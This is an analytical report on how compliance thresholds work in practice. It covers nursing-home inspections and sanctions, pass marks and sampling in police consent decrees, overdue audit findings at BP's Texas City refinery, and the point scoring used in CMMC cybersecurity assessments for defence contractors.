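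The evidence supports the complaint that inspectors understate harm, but it gives less support to the claim that they do so mainly to avoid the consequences. Lack of time, staff and training would cause problems under any threshold. An inspector who overlooks a pressure sore would also overlook it under a strict-compliance rule, and would have to spend more time on trivial breaches. The harm-based threshold at least directs correction and penalties towards the residents most at risk. Its weakness is that grades depend on judgement, so it is hard to tell a lenient grade from an honest one without a second inspection.

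Federal law requires CMS to monitor inspections in at least 5 per cent of each state's homes every year, but most of this monitoring is weaker than a repeat inspection. In about 80 per cent of cases between 2002 and 2007, federal staff accompanied the state team and rated its work. The state inspectors knew that someone was watching and may have been more careful than usual. In Wyoming, a third of the repeat inspections found serious deficiencies that state teams had missed, yet in 18 accompanied visits the state's teams never received an unsatisfactory rating for investigating or determining deficiencies.

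The GAO's *Nursing Homes* update reports that 14.1 per cent of repeat inspections in fiscal year 2008 revealed understated serious deficiencies, down from 16.5 per cent in 2007. The share that revealed missed deficiencies at levels D to F rose slightly, to 74.8 per cent. These lower levels affect substantial compliance most directly, because a home whose only failing is a missed level D deficiency will pass.

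### Plans accepted as proof

A home may not correct a deficiency even when it has been graded accurately. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed nine state agencies, taking a random sample of 100 deficiencies from each, and found that seven had not always verified corrections. Those seven lacked sufficient evidence that they had checked 326 (47 per cent) of their 700 sampled deficiencies.

For less serious deficiencies, six of the seven agencies routinely accepted a home's plan of correction as confirmation of compliance. A home that had missed its drug reviews could therefore be certified as back in substantial compliance by stating that it would resume them, without providing evidence that it had.

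The review found that the agencies could not show that homes had corrected 326 problems, so an outsider could not tell a home that had fixed its problems from one that had only filed the paperwork. It did not find that the problems went uncorrected. Some homes may have done the work without anyone asking for proof. Three of the seven agencies had technical trouble with the software for storing evidence, so they may have made some checks and lost the record. The 47 per cent is not a national estimate, because the inspector general selected the nine states.

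CMS agreed to improve its guidance and work with the states on the software. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) later reviewed how CMS oversees the state agencies. It cited the earlier failures to verify corrections and a separate finding that several states fell far short in inspecting homes promptly after serious complaints.

### Repeated relapse

A nursing home can correct its deficiencies and later fall out of compliance again. In its 2007 report, GAO followed 63 homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas through fiscal years 2000 to 2005. It had chosen them for an earlier study because of their poor records, so they do not represent nursing homes in general. Thirty-one went in and out of compliance more than once, and eight did so at least seven times. After correcting their deficiencies, homes stayed in compliance for a median of 133 days, and in 28 per cent of cases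 they were out again within 60 days.

One Michigan home had nine separate periods of non-compliance over six years, totaling 1,060 days, or almost half the time. Inspectors cited it for poor treatment or prevention of pressure sores in the first, third, eighth and ninth periods. CMS fined the home in all nine and stopped payment for new admissions in eight. The longest period lasted 185 days, and a home faces termination after about six months. Because each return to compliance ended the countdown, the home could keep failing for years and stay open. GAO recommended that CMS consider counting the total time a home spends out of compliance, which would have added these periods together.

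The policy of immediate sanctions had a similar flaw. Two findings of actual harm triggered a sanction only if the home had returned to compliance between them, so a home that corrected nothing could avoid the sanction. Earlier findings also stopped counting after a routine inspection with no serious deficiency. Inspectors found actual harm at one Pennsylvania home in all seven inspections over nine months, but only two pairs of those inspections triggered the policy. CMS said that requiring a return to compliance was meant to give homes a chance to improve, but agreed to drop that requirement for homes that had failed to correct an earlier deficiency.

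The fines were small. For failures short of immediate jeopardy, the median fine was $500 a day in the first half of the period and $350 in the second. The maximum was $3,000. One CMS official said that the agency generally hesitated to fine homes more than $200 a day, partly because larger fines could bankrupt some of them, but conceded that the amounts were too low to deter homes. A home that appealed did not have to pay until the appeal was over. One such home in Michigan paid its $21,600 fine more than two years after the inspection.

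Termination was even rarer. CMS notified the 63 homes of 123 terminations and carried out two. In 2001, it postponed one Texas home's termination three times, from April to September, then cancelled it because the home had corrected its deficiencies. Inspectors later cited the home for eight cases of actual harm, and it closed voluntarily in 2004.

Officials had reasons to hold back, since moving frail residents can harm them and families want a home nearby. GAO examined the concern about access for four of the worst homes and found between two and 37 other homes within ten miles of each, but it did not establish that those homes had free beds. A penalty that also harms residents is hard to use, and an owner who knows this has less reason to fear it.

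### The rules in 2026

The enforcement rules in force in July 2026 still give homes three months before payment for new admissions must stop and six months before termination. Both periods still start at the inspection that found the failure, so a home that complies in time and then relapses gets a new six months. The rules on fines have changed more than these deadlines.

CMS may now collect a fine and hold it in escrow while an appeal continues. It can collect once an informal review of the dispute is complete or 90 days after it notifies the home, whichever comes first. GAO recommended earlier collection in 2007 and CMS adopted the change in 2011, so a home can no longer count on an appeal to delay payment for years.

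Amendments of August 2024 allow CMS to impose both a daily fine and a fine for a particular instance after the same inspection, which it previously could not do. CMS and the states may also now fine a home for non-compliance that inspectors had already cited, going back over the last three standard inspections. A home can thus be fined for failures it has since corrected, which makes a cycle of brief repairs more expensive. But the eCFR text allows these penalties and does not require them, and CMS already had the power to impose much larger fines than it chose to in 2007.

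One provision deals with relapse. If three consecutive standard inspections find "substandard quality of care", CMS must stop paying for new admissions and the state must send in a monitor. The home must then show both that it complies and that it will remain in compliance. A sale does not reset the count unless the new owner shows that the past failures are no longer relevant. But the definition of substandard care covers only certain requirements and excludes isolated cases of actual harm. A home that seriously injures one resident before each of three inspections, without placing anyone in immediate jeopardy, would not trigger the provision.

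## The percentage tests in police reform agreements

Agreements to reform US police departments require a department to stay in compliance, usually for a year or two, before a judge releases it. This requirement is meant to prevent the kind of relapse seen in nursing homes. A police monitor usually counts how often officers followed a rule and compares the percentage with a pass mark, rather than grading each failure by its harm.

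In 1994 Congress let the Justice Department sue a police force when the Department has reasonable cause to believe that the force has a "pattern or practice" of unconstitutional policing. Cities usually settle by signing a consent decree, which requires them to carry out a detailed list of reforms and pay for an independent, court-appointed monitor to check the reforms. PORAC, a California police officers' association, objects in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that the Department relies on its own investigations and so avoids having to prove the pattern in court.

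### From numbered paragraphs to changed practice

A promise to stop using excessive force is hard to audit, so a decree divides it into numbered paragraphs, each with a duty that an outsider can check. Paragraph 61 of the Los Angeles decree, which the city signed in 2001, required the police to separate officers involved in a shooting until each had given a statement. Paragraph 72 required a log of search warrants. Albuquerque's agreement has 276 measurable paragraphs, according to a local blog post, *Federal Court Hearing on 19th Federal Monitor's Report* (Dinelli, 2024).

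Albuquerque's monitor judged compliance at three levels. The police department reached primary compliance by writing a suitable policy, secondary compliance by training its staff in it, and operational compliance when officers followed it in their daily work. The pass mark was 95 per cent. Dinelli reports that by June 2024 the department had scored 100 per cent on the first two levels and 96 per cent on the third.

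Compliance in practice tends to come last because a chief can order a new policy or a training course but cannot be present at every arrest. In Los Angeles, for example, attendance at a course for officers who train recruits rose from under 30 per cent to 94 per cent in two months.

If every paragraph counts equally, a score of 96 per cent leaves about 11 of Albuquerque's 276 paragraphs unmet. The score does not show whether those 11 concern paperwork or the use of deadly force. Some other regimes, such as the one for US defence contractors, give more weight to the more important requirements.

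Los Angeles used percentages earlier but less strictly. The *Report of the Independent Monitor for the Los Angeles Police Department* (Office of the Independent Monitor, 2004) covers 45 paragraphs and sub-paragraphs. The police complied with 15 and failed 21, and the monitor withheld judgement on nine. The police failed a whole paragraph if they failed at any one of three levels, which were much like Albuquerque's.

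The monitor reviewed the separation of officers in 26 shootings and found two failures, so the department passed with a compliance rate of 92 per cent. The monitor had excluded three other incidents in which the number of officers and the tactical situation made full separation impossible. Counting those as failures would have lowered the rate to little more than 80 per cent. The exclusions look reasonable, but they show how much a percentage can depend on which cases the auditor counts.

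A compliance rate of 80 per cent was apparently too low to pass. Gerald Chaleff, the police official overseeing the reforms, reported around the same time that the department complied with 118 of 152 provisions and had reached 80 per cent or more on another 16. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Key Period Begins in Reform of LAPD*, that substantial compliance would not be "mechanistically determined".

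The result also depends on what the auditor measures. The Independent Monitor checked a sample of search warrants against the Los Angeles logs and found that 100 per cent had been logged, but only 60 per cent of the entries were complete. The rest lacked details such as the date or the commanding officer's signature.

A more serious example concerns 40 completed investigations into shootings and other serious uses of force. The department passed four paragraphs based on these files because, among other things, detectives of the right rank had run the investigations and a review board had considered each one. Yet in the same investigations, the monitor found unrecorded interviews, witnesses nobody had questioned and unsecured evidence, all of which the department's own reviewers had missed. The monitor described these problems prominently in the report and failed the department elsewhere,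 but anyone reading only those four paragraphs would have seen a perfect record.

### What a sample can show

A monitor cannot read every file in a large department, so some results are based on samples, and a department can pass or fail such a test by chance. For the warrant paragraphs, the Los Angeles monitor drew 76 files at random from 365.

Suppose officers follow a rule 90 per cent of the time and the pass mark is 95 per cent. The monitor draws 50 files at random. The department passes if at most two are defective, because 48 out of 50 is 96 per cent and 47 out of 50 is only 94. Adding the chances of no defective files, one and two gives:

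0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 + 1,225 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^48 ≈ 0.005 + 0.029 + 0.078 = 0.112

(The 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two files from 50.) The department therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of passing, although its true failure rate is twice the permitted rate. The table gives the chance of passing for other samples and other true rates, assuming that defects occur independently from file to file.

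| True compliance rate | 50 files | 100 files | 200 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 95% | 54% | 62% | 58% |
| 97% | 81% | 92% | 96% |

A larger sample makes both kinds of mistake rarer. With 200 files, the department at 90 per cent almost never passes, and the one at 97 per cent fails only 4 per cent of the time instead of 19. But a department exactly at the pass mark has a little better than an even chance of passing, whatever the sample size. The monitor must also read four times as many files, at the city's expense.

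Sampling error can delay release as well as hasten it. If Albuquerque's officers had followed all 276 paragraphs 97 per cent of the time and the monitor had tested each paragraph on 50 files, about 52 paragraphs would have failed by chance. A judge who insisted on a pass in every paragraph at once could have kept a good department under supervision indefinitely.

Requiring a department to pass repeatedly has a similar effect. A department at 90 per cent compliance has roughly one chance in 6,400 of passing four independent audits of 50 files in a row, so it is very unlikely to be released by luck. But a department at 97 per cent has only a 43 per cent chance of passing all four. With 200 files in each audit, that chance rises to about 85 per cent. Requiring a long period of compliance is therefore fairer when the samples are large or when the court tolerates an occasional miss.

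Some failures are too large to be due to chance. In Los Angeles, a third of the sampled warrant files lacked a supervisor's initials on every page of the affidavit. A department that complied 95 per cent of the time would almost never produce a sample that bad.

For rare events, a larger sample may not exist. The monitor could not add to the 26 Los Angeles shootings from the six-month period by reading more files. A review of every shooting in a period describes that period without sampling error, but two failures in 26 are still weak evidence of how officers will behave in the next period. Under a strict 95 per cent rule, the second failure would have put the department out of compliance.

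### Sustained compliance and Oakland's 23 years

The Los Angeles decree required two years of compliance before supervision could end. By early 2004 the city was so far behind on a computer system to identify officers at risk of misconduct that the monitor doubted it would be finished two years before the scheduled end date. One slow project could extend the whole agreement, even if the police complied with everything else.

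Oakland shows how far such extensions can go. Its agreement came from a private lawsuit. In 2000 a new officer reported that a group of colleagues known as the "Riders" were abusing their power, and prosecutors charged four of them with offences including planting evidence and assault. None was convicted, as three were acquitted after two juries deadlocked on most of the charges and the fourth is a fugitive, according to the Associated Press' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The city paid $11 million to settle with 119 plaintiffs and in 2003 agreed to a list of reforms.

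The list had 51 tasks, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the work to take five years at most, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*. One of those lawyers, Jim Chanin, says the city and its police "did absolutely nothing" for the first nine years. Progress became steadier after a new chief took over in 2013, though scandals kept interrupting it.

By then the court was focusing on the remaining tasks. City of Oakland's *Joint CMC Statement*, a court filing, lists 11 "last remaining and most critical" tasks. The department met eight of them in May 2025. A year later the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported compliance with all 51 tasks, according to Courthouse News. The last three concerned the speed of internal investigations, the handling of citizens' complaints and the consistency of discipline.

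In August 2026 Warshaw reported that the department had slipped below its target of finishing 85 per cent of its most serious internal investigations within six months. In the first quarter of the year it had finished 83 per cent on time. In a quarter with 60 such cases, the shortfall would be a single case. The police chief, James Beere, told the court that he did not want to sacrifice the integrity of investigations to meet a deadline. Many of the investigations concerned shootings, and some had led to criminal charges against officers.

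Chanin pointed out that the pass mark already allowed 15 per cent of cases to run late, so more cases were late than the two-point shortfall suggested. He and his colleague John Burris asked for another year of oversight, this time led by the city's civilian Police Commission, though Chanin was "cautiously willing" to see the agreement end. Judge William Orrick ended it on 29 September and thanked the officers for achieving substantial compliance, according to KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years*.

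According to the City of Oakland's *Police Commission* page, release requires full and sustained compliance for at least one year. When Orrick made his decision, only about four months had passed since Warshaw first reported all 51 tasks met, and the department had since missed one of them. Orrick evidently did not apply the condition strictly. That seems defensible after 23 years and with a shortfall of two percentage points, but it means that the percentage influenced his decision but did not determine it.

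A federal judge has been ending Baltimore's 2017 police consent decree in stages. In April 2026 he ended three more sections after finding that the police had complied with them for more than a year, according to CBS News' *Baltimore police found compliant in several more sections of federal consent decree*.

The rest of the decree stays in force, including oversight of a backlog of several hundred disciplinary hearings. Under this method, one slow reform does not delay release from the others, but the monitor stops checking the released sections while the department is still changing.

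### Compliance and outcomes

A police department can comply with the paragraphs of its agreement without achieving the agreement's purpose. Dinelli, a critic writing on his own blog, complained that police shootings in Albuquerque continued at a "deeply troubling rate" even as operational compliance reached 96 per cent. The number of shootings also depends on things the police don't control, such as violent crime. But the complaint is plausible, because a department can report and investigate every shooting properly without having fewer of them.

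*Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) described the Los Angeles decree as one of the most ambitious experiments in American police reform. But a study of one city over time cannot separate a decree's effect from the effects of a new chief or other changes in the same years.

Comparing supervised cities with unsupervised ones would help, but the two groups differ from the start. The Justice Department picks departments with serious problems, often after an especially bad period, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

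KTVU reports that Oakland's payouts over police misconduct have fallen sharply. But Chanin told the court that the department disciplines Black officers at twice the rate of white officers, even though the monitor had found it compliant on the consistency of discipline. The compliance finding doesn't explain that gap, though the gap doesn't prove that the department disciplines Black and white officers differently for the same conduct.

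### Paying the monitor

Monitors, unlike auditors who hope to keep a client, have a financial reason to find that a department is not ready, because they earn fees only while supervision lasts. Oakland's oversight cost roughly $1 million a year, about $23 million in total, more than twice what the city paid the original plaintiffs. Albuquerque agreed to pay its monitoring team $1.6 million a year, then negotiated a cut to about $1.1 million in 2023, when operational compliance had reached 92 per cent, according to the City of Albuquerque's *City reduces payment to DOJ Monitor as APD reaches end of Settlement Agreement* (2023).

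These sums show that the incentive existed, but not that it changed any monitor's findings. Chanin, who wanted the reforms to succeed, blames the city for Oakland's lost decade. The Los Angeles monitor stood to earn more from the extension it warned of, but anyone could verify that the computer system was late. Judges decide when supervision ends, though they rely heavily on what monitors tell them.

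The Justice Department responded to the criticism in 2021 by limiting monitors' fees and terms. A cap on fees lowers the city's annual cost, but the monitor still loses income by reporting success. A fixed term more directly addresses the incentive to delay that report, provided that renewal is not routine.

### Endings in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 several agreements have ended, or failed to start, for reasons other than a full period of sustained compliance. When Albuquerque reached full compliance, the ACLU of New Mexico said that the city would have to sustain it for two years. The city was still short of full compliance in August 2023, so it had not sustained it for two years by May 2025, when the city and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to end the agreement. Many individual reforms may have lasted that long.

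The compliance evaluators' contract in Springfield, Massachusetts, ran out in April 2026. The city asked the court to dismiss its 2022 decree, and the court did so in May. City officials said they had largely finished the reforms before federal policy changed. In their last filing, the evaluators noted progress but stressed the need to make sure it continued, according to WAMC's *Consent decree demanding extensive reforms at Springfield PD comes to an end* (2026). Cleveland's judge, by contrast, refused a joint request to end supervision in May.

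Louisville's decree never took effect. The city signed it in December 2024, and the Justice Department, under a new administration, moved to withdraw in May 2025. Judge Benjamin Beaton dismissed the case at the end of 2025, and a future administration cannot revive it. According to Louisville Public Media's *Judge tosses out federal police reform plan for Louisville* (2026), he wrote that the parties had not tied the decree to specific violations, so he "lacked a basis to order such sweeping reforms".

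Louisville has since adopted its own plan, with many of the same reforms, and hired a consulting firm to monitor it. The monitors will report to a 22-member commission, which can comment on the city's progress but has no court order to enforce.

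## Unresolved audit findings in refineries and chemical plants

The US safety standard for refineries and chemical plants requires operators to respond to every finding of their safety audits and correct every deficiency, however small, with no passing score. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was behind on this duty when an explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005.

The standard took effect in 1992, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, enforces it. Congress had asked for it after disasters such as the 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 people. The standard covers process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. A company can have a good record on personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, while its process safety gets worse.

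### A duty to correct every deficiency

The standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, leaves operators to write much of the detail themselves. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires an operator to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures for stages such as start-up and emergency shutdown, and set safe limits for temperatures and pressures. The operator must then follow what it has written.

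At least every three years, the operator must certify that it has audited its compliance with the standard. The audit must verify that the procedures "are adequate and are being followed". The only qualification the standard sets is that at least one auditor must know the process. The auditor can be an employee, and the operator doesn't have to send the report to OSHA. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule on chemical accidents also requires an audit every three years, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes* (2022).

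For each audit finding, the operator must "promptly determine and document an appropriate response" and document that it has corrected the deficiency. The operator has similar duties for recommendations from serious-incident investigations and hazard analyses, and those from hazard analyses also need a written schedule. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the operator must repair it before using it again, or soon afterwards if the operator can keep the process safe in the meantime.

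Under this standard, the owner of the chemical warehouse would have to correct the outdated label and the missing training record as well as test the alarm. The standard uses words such as "promptly" and "timely" rather than a fixed deadline like the three years that federal agencies get. The operator therefore decides many matters that a compliance threshold would otherwise determine, including what response is appropriate and which of several hundred open items to deal with first.

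### Overdue findings at Texas City

BP took over the Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with the previous owner, Amoco, in 1999. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that BP's own auditors had already identified many of the problems that led to an explosion there.

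Auditors from other BP sites reviewed the refinery's process safety in 2001. They found that 9 per cent of the recommendations from its hazard analyses were still open, some since 1993, and that 15 per cent of these open items were overdue. A second audit in 2004 found 20 per cent of open action items overdue. It also found that many relief valves, which release excess pressure, had no engineering documents showing that they were the right size. The refinery had known about the missing documents for about ten years.

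Each audit lasted a week. The auditors mainly reviewed management systems and did little checking of what workers did, but they still found serious faults. The refinery's main failure was in how it handled these findings.

The refinery also tracked the share of process-safety actions it had closed, with a target of 90 per cent. The share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said it had dropped since 2003, when the company removed the measure from the formula for staff bonuses. By the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33 per cent of the actions arising from incident investigations.

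Underfunding was part of the explanation. An internal audit in 2003 found that budgets were too small to deal with risks the refinery had already identified. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP executives nevertheless sought a further 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's manager got less than half of the cut reversed. The site had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. According to Merritt (2007), at least one member of BP's executive board had seen safety audits that showed the effects of underinvestment.

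The Texas City refinery's safety record looked good because its injury rate was a third of the industry average, although three workers had died there in 2004. Executives considered intervening but decided against it because the injury figures had improved.

### The explosion and the items closed on paper

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that makes components for petrol overfilled one of its towers. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower's relief valves opened and sent liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum was too small, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that was open to the air. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near office trailers close to the drum, and injured another 180.

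The first hazard analysis of this unit, in 1993, included an action item to review whether its relief valves were the right size. A contractor studied the pipes leading from the valves to the drum but left out the pipe from the tower that later overflowed. In March 1994 an engineer read the study and wrongly concluded that it covered every pipe. The refinery used that conclusion to close the action item.

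This mistake affected a decision in 2002, when a project team considered connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping hydrocarbons. The team rejected the idea because there was no up-to-date study of the relief valves and their pipes. The next hazard analysis, in 2003, again listed a review as an action item, with a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion. The item was therefore open but not overdue when the drum overflowed, and a manager who looked only at overdue actions would not have seen it.

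An item is closed when someone records the action as finished, but the hazard is smaller only if the plant or the way people run it has changed. To close the relief-valve item properly, an engineer would have had to calculate how much liquid the valves could release and show that the drum could hold it. Someone who checked only for a signed form would have found nothing wrong.

The refinery's computerised work-order system did not require anyone to verify that a repair was complete, so maintenance staff could close an order with the work undone. During the fatal start-up, workers ticked off critical steps that they had not carried out.

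Even a test can create a misleading record. Technicians checked the drum's high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a rod, which hid a defect in the float. Investigators later found that the float was corroded and had a hole in it, which is probably why the alarm failed on the day of the incident.

In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery because relief valves in another unit did not discharge to a safe place, and it listed a closed system with a flare as one acceptable remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in 1994 after Amoco stated that it had analysed the valves under an industry guide and that the hazards either did not exist or had been corrected. The settlement allowed OSHA to check Amoco's analysis, but OSHA never made a follow-up inspection.

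Texas City shows why a closure rate is a poor measure of safety. The rate counts a new label the same as a relief-valve study, so a manager can raise it fastest by doing the easy items first. If it also affects bonuses, staff have a reason to close items too soon. Removing the rate from the bonus formula did not solve the problem at Texas City, where the rate then fell. A better incentive would reward corrections that someone else had verified, with more weight on corrections of dangerous problems. The case does not show how often items closed only on paper conceal a hazard elsewhere, because people investigating an explosion naturally concentrate on the items connected with it. Many of the refinery's closed items may have been sound.

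### The settlement and the 2009 penalties

After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations that it classed as wilful and serious enough to penalise individually. Over the previous 20 years, in which ten people had died at the site, OSHA had proposed $270,255 in penalties there and collected $77,860. It also rarely looked for problems before an accident. From 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA carried out only nine planned inspections of the comprehensive type designed for this standard, none at a refinery.

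In a September 2005 settlement, BP agreed to pay $21 million, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history, and to have an independent auditor evaluate its process safety programme. According to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, BP also had to carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations and determine whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. It had until 22 September 2009 to finish. The standard requires neither an outside auditor nor a deadline.

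At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel's review appeared in early 2007. The panel's consultants found that staff had carried out some equipment tests improperly and left others overdue, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007). The panel recommended a safety auditing system and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years.

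The panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting", according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). They could both be right, since managers may cut a maintenance budget without intending to make a plant less safe. Merritt said in a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007) that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits of process safety. Either failure would leave a refinery manager with corrections the refinery couldn't afford to make.

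OSHA began a monitoring inspection of BP in May 2009 and proposed penalties of $87.43 million that October. The penalties covered 270 failures to abate, which were items BP had agreed to correct and had not, and 439 new wilful violations. Convenience Store News' *OSHA Issues Record-Breaking $87M in Fines to BP* gives the maximum penalties at the time as $7,000 a day for each uncorrected item and $70,000 for each wilful violation. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Slammed with $87 Million Penalty, Largest OSHA Fine Ever* (2009), OSHA charged for 30 days on every uncorrected item, which comes to a proposed penalty of $210,000 per item.

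| Violation | Number | Penalty for each | Proposed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing studies of pressure-relief devices | 28 | $210,000 | $5.88 million |
| Failure to apply an industry standard for automatic safety systems | 242 | $210,000 | $50.82 million |
| New wilful violations | 439 | $70,000 | $30.73 million |

The figures in the first two rows come from PropertyCasualty360's *more pain at the pump* (2009). The missing studies were the same kind of work that was requested in the hazard analysis in 1993 and that auditors found incomplete in 2004.

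BP contested all the citations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*. Government lawyers then discovered that OSHA had counted 29 of the uncorrected items twice, which reduced that part of the penalty to $50.6 million. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay all of it. BP later settled 409 of the new violations for $13.027 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*, or about $32,000 each, less than half what OSHA had proposed.

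BP was therefore fined more for breaking a promise to correct a hazard than for a newly discovered violation. The higher fine makes sense as a way to enforce corrections, because the company already knows about the hazard and has had time to remove it. OSHA said it chose the highest penalty partly because BP knew the hazards so well. Still, the $50.6 million fine was only about 5 per cent of the refinery's 2004 profit.

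OSHA can impose the daily penalties only if it has already cited the violation and the citation has become final. The overdue items in BP's own audits of 2001 and 2004 did not meet that condition. OSHA could have cited BP for failing to resolve them, but only after inspecting the refinery and reading the audits.

OSHA acknowledged that BP had made many safety changes but said it had missed several extremely important terms of the settlement, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP to Pay $50.6 Million Fine for Failures at Refinery* (2010). Under a substantial-compliance test, BP could have argued that those changes were enough, but here they did not excuse the items it had left undone.

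The 2010 agreement gave OSHA more ways to respond if BP fell behind again. According to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, the Secretary of Labor could ask a federal appeals court to enforce the agreement, and OSHA could end it if BP did not act reasonably and in good faith.

### Industry practice as a legal benchmark

Most of OSHA's 2009 penalty concerned a standard published by the International Society of Automation, a professional body. The standard covers the sensors and controls that shut down a process before it becomes dangerous. In June 2006 the independent auditor recommended that BP adopt it at Texas City. BP had agreed to carry out the auditor's feasible recommendations, so the standard became a legal obligation.

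OSHA's own standard makes some industry rules binding without any such agreement. Operators must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and must follow those practices when they inspect and test it. Older equipment may meet codes that engineers no longer use, if the operator determines and documents that it is safe. Relying on industry practices saves OSHA from writing rules for every piece of equipment and lets the requirements change as engineering improves, but it also gives the industry considerable influence over its own legal obligations.

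Engineering codes typically use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. OSHA's standard does not settle whether an operator breaks the law by ignoring a "should", for example if a refinery points a relief valve at an office when a code advises that the valve "should" discharge away from occupied buildings.

Those who think "should" provisions are binding can argue that the law refers to good practice, which includes advice most competent engineers follow. Otherwise, a committee of industry engineers could weaken a legal duty by changing "shall" to "should". Opponents can argue that the committee chose "should" deliberately, often because the right design varies from site to site. Treating the word as "shall" would create a rule that neither the committee nor OSHA had adopted, and it might lead committees to publish less advice.

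A compromise is to let an operator depart from the advice if it can show that its alternative is safe. Similarly, under OSHA's non-binding guidance to the standard, operators should document that any design departing from applicable codes is suitable. This approach seems sensible because it allows for unusual sites but would still require the refinery with the valve pointing at the office to justify that design. AI laws that refer to industry best practice raise the same question, but the AI industry has much less settled practice.

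Full compliance with a code may not be enough if the code has gaps. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to pressure relief, which Amoco relied on in 1994, was the generally accepted standard when the Texas City refinery exploded. It listed 16 causes of excess pressure but omitted overfilling a vessel with liquid. It also contained little advice on where to put a stack like the refinery's, except that supporting one from an existing tower was often cheaper. The Chemical Safety Board still judged that the drum fell short of good practice because it was too small, and asked the institute to revise the guide.

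BP's internal rules were stricter than the guide. A policy inherited from Amoco required the refinery to replace such stacks with a flare or closed system whenever it made major modifications. The refinery replaced the drum and stack in 1997 but did not add a flare. Managers later said this was a "replacement in kind" and so did not count as a major modification. OSHA's standard exempts replacements in kind from its rules on reviewing changes, but the company's policy contained no such exemption.

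The duty to follow good engineering practice is also limited to equipment and its inspection. Industry guides advise companies to review the safety effects of staff cuts and reorganisations, but OSHA's standard requires a review only for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The Chemical Safety Board argued that a wider rule would help prevent disasters. By 2025, the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB Looks Back at 20 Years Since Texas City Refinery Explosion* (2025) reported that the exception was the revision of OSHA's standard. The version in force in August 2026 still does not require a refinery to review the safety effects of cutting its maintenance budget.

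## The minimum cybersecurity score for US defence contractors

Under the Pentagon's published rules, a contractor that holds sensitive information must score at least 88 out of 110 points to pass its cybersecurity test. A contractor that scores at least 88 but less than 110 has 180 days to correct what is missing. Refineries must also correct everything their audits find, but the audits have no pass mark and the corrections have no fixed deadline.

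The test is part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 is for contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but still needs protection, such as some engineering drawings. Level 2's 110 requirements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and fall into 14 families, according to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards*. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements for certain contracts.

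Under the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Pentagon officials responsible for a purchase decide whether a firm at Level 2 assesses itself or hires an accredited private assessor. An assessment is valid for three years, and a senior representative of the firm must affirm every year that it still complies. The Pentagon's own assessors can re-examine any contractor, and their result overrides the earlier one.

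### How the points work

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases each deduction on the damage that a missing safeguard could cause.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect of missing one | Can the contractor fix it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of data | No |
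| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | No |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the contractor has done | Only encryption, and only at 3 points |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Yes, with five exceptions |
| None | 1 (the security plan) | The assessment cannot go ahead | No |

The deductions add up to 313 points, so a contractor that did nothing would score −203.

The two requirements with variable deductions are multi-factor login and encryption. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A contractor loses three points if it has multi-factor login only for remote users and administrators, and five if it has it for nobody. It loses three points if its encryption lacks federal validation, and five if it has no encryption. On every other requirement, the contractor gets all the points or none, and it gets none if the assessor finds that any of the requirement's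 objectives is unmet.

### The conditional pass

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements gets final status. One that misses some can get conditional status under 32 CFR 170.21, with a remediation plan for the rest. Its score divided by 110 must be at least 0.8, which gives the minimum of 88. Each requirement in the plan must be worth only one point, apart from encryption that is in use but not validated. The plan also cannot include any of six named requirements:

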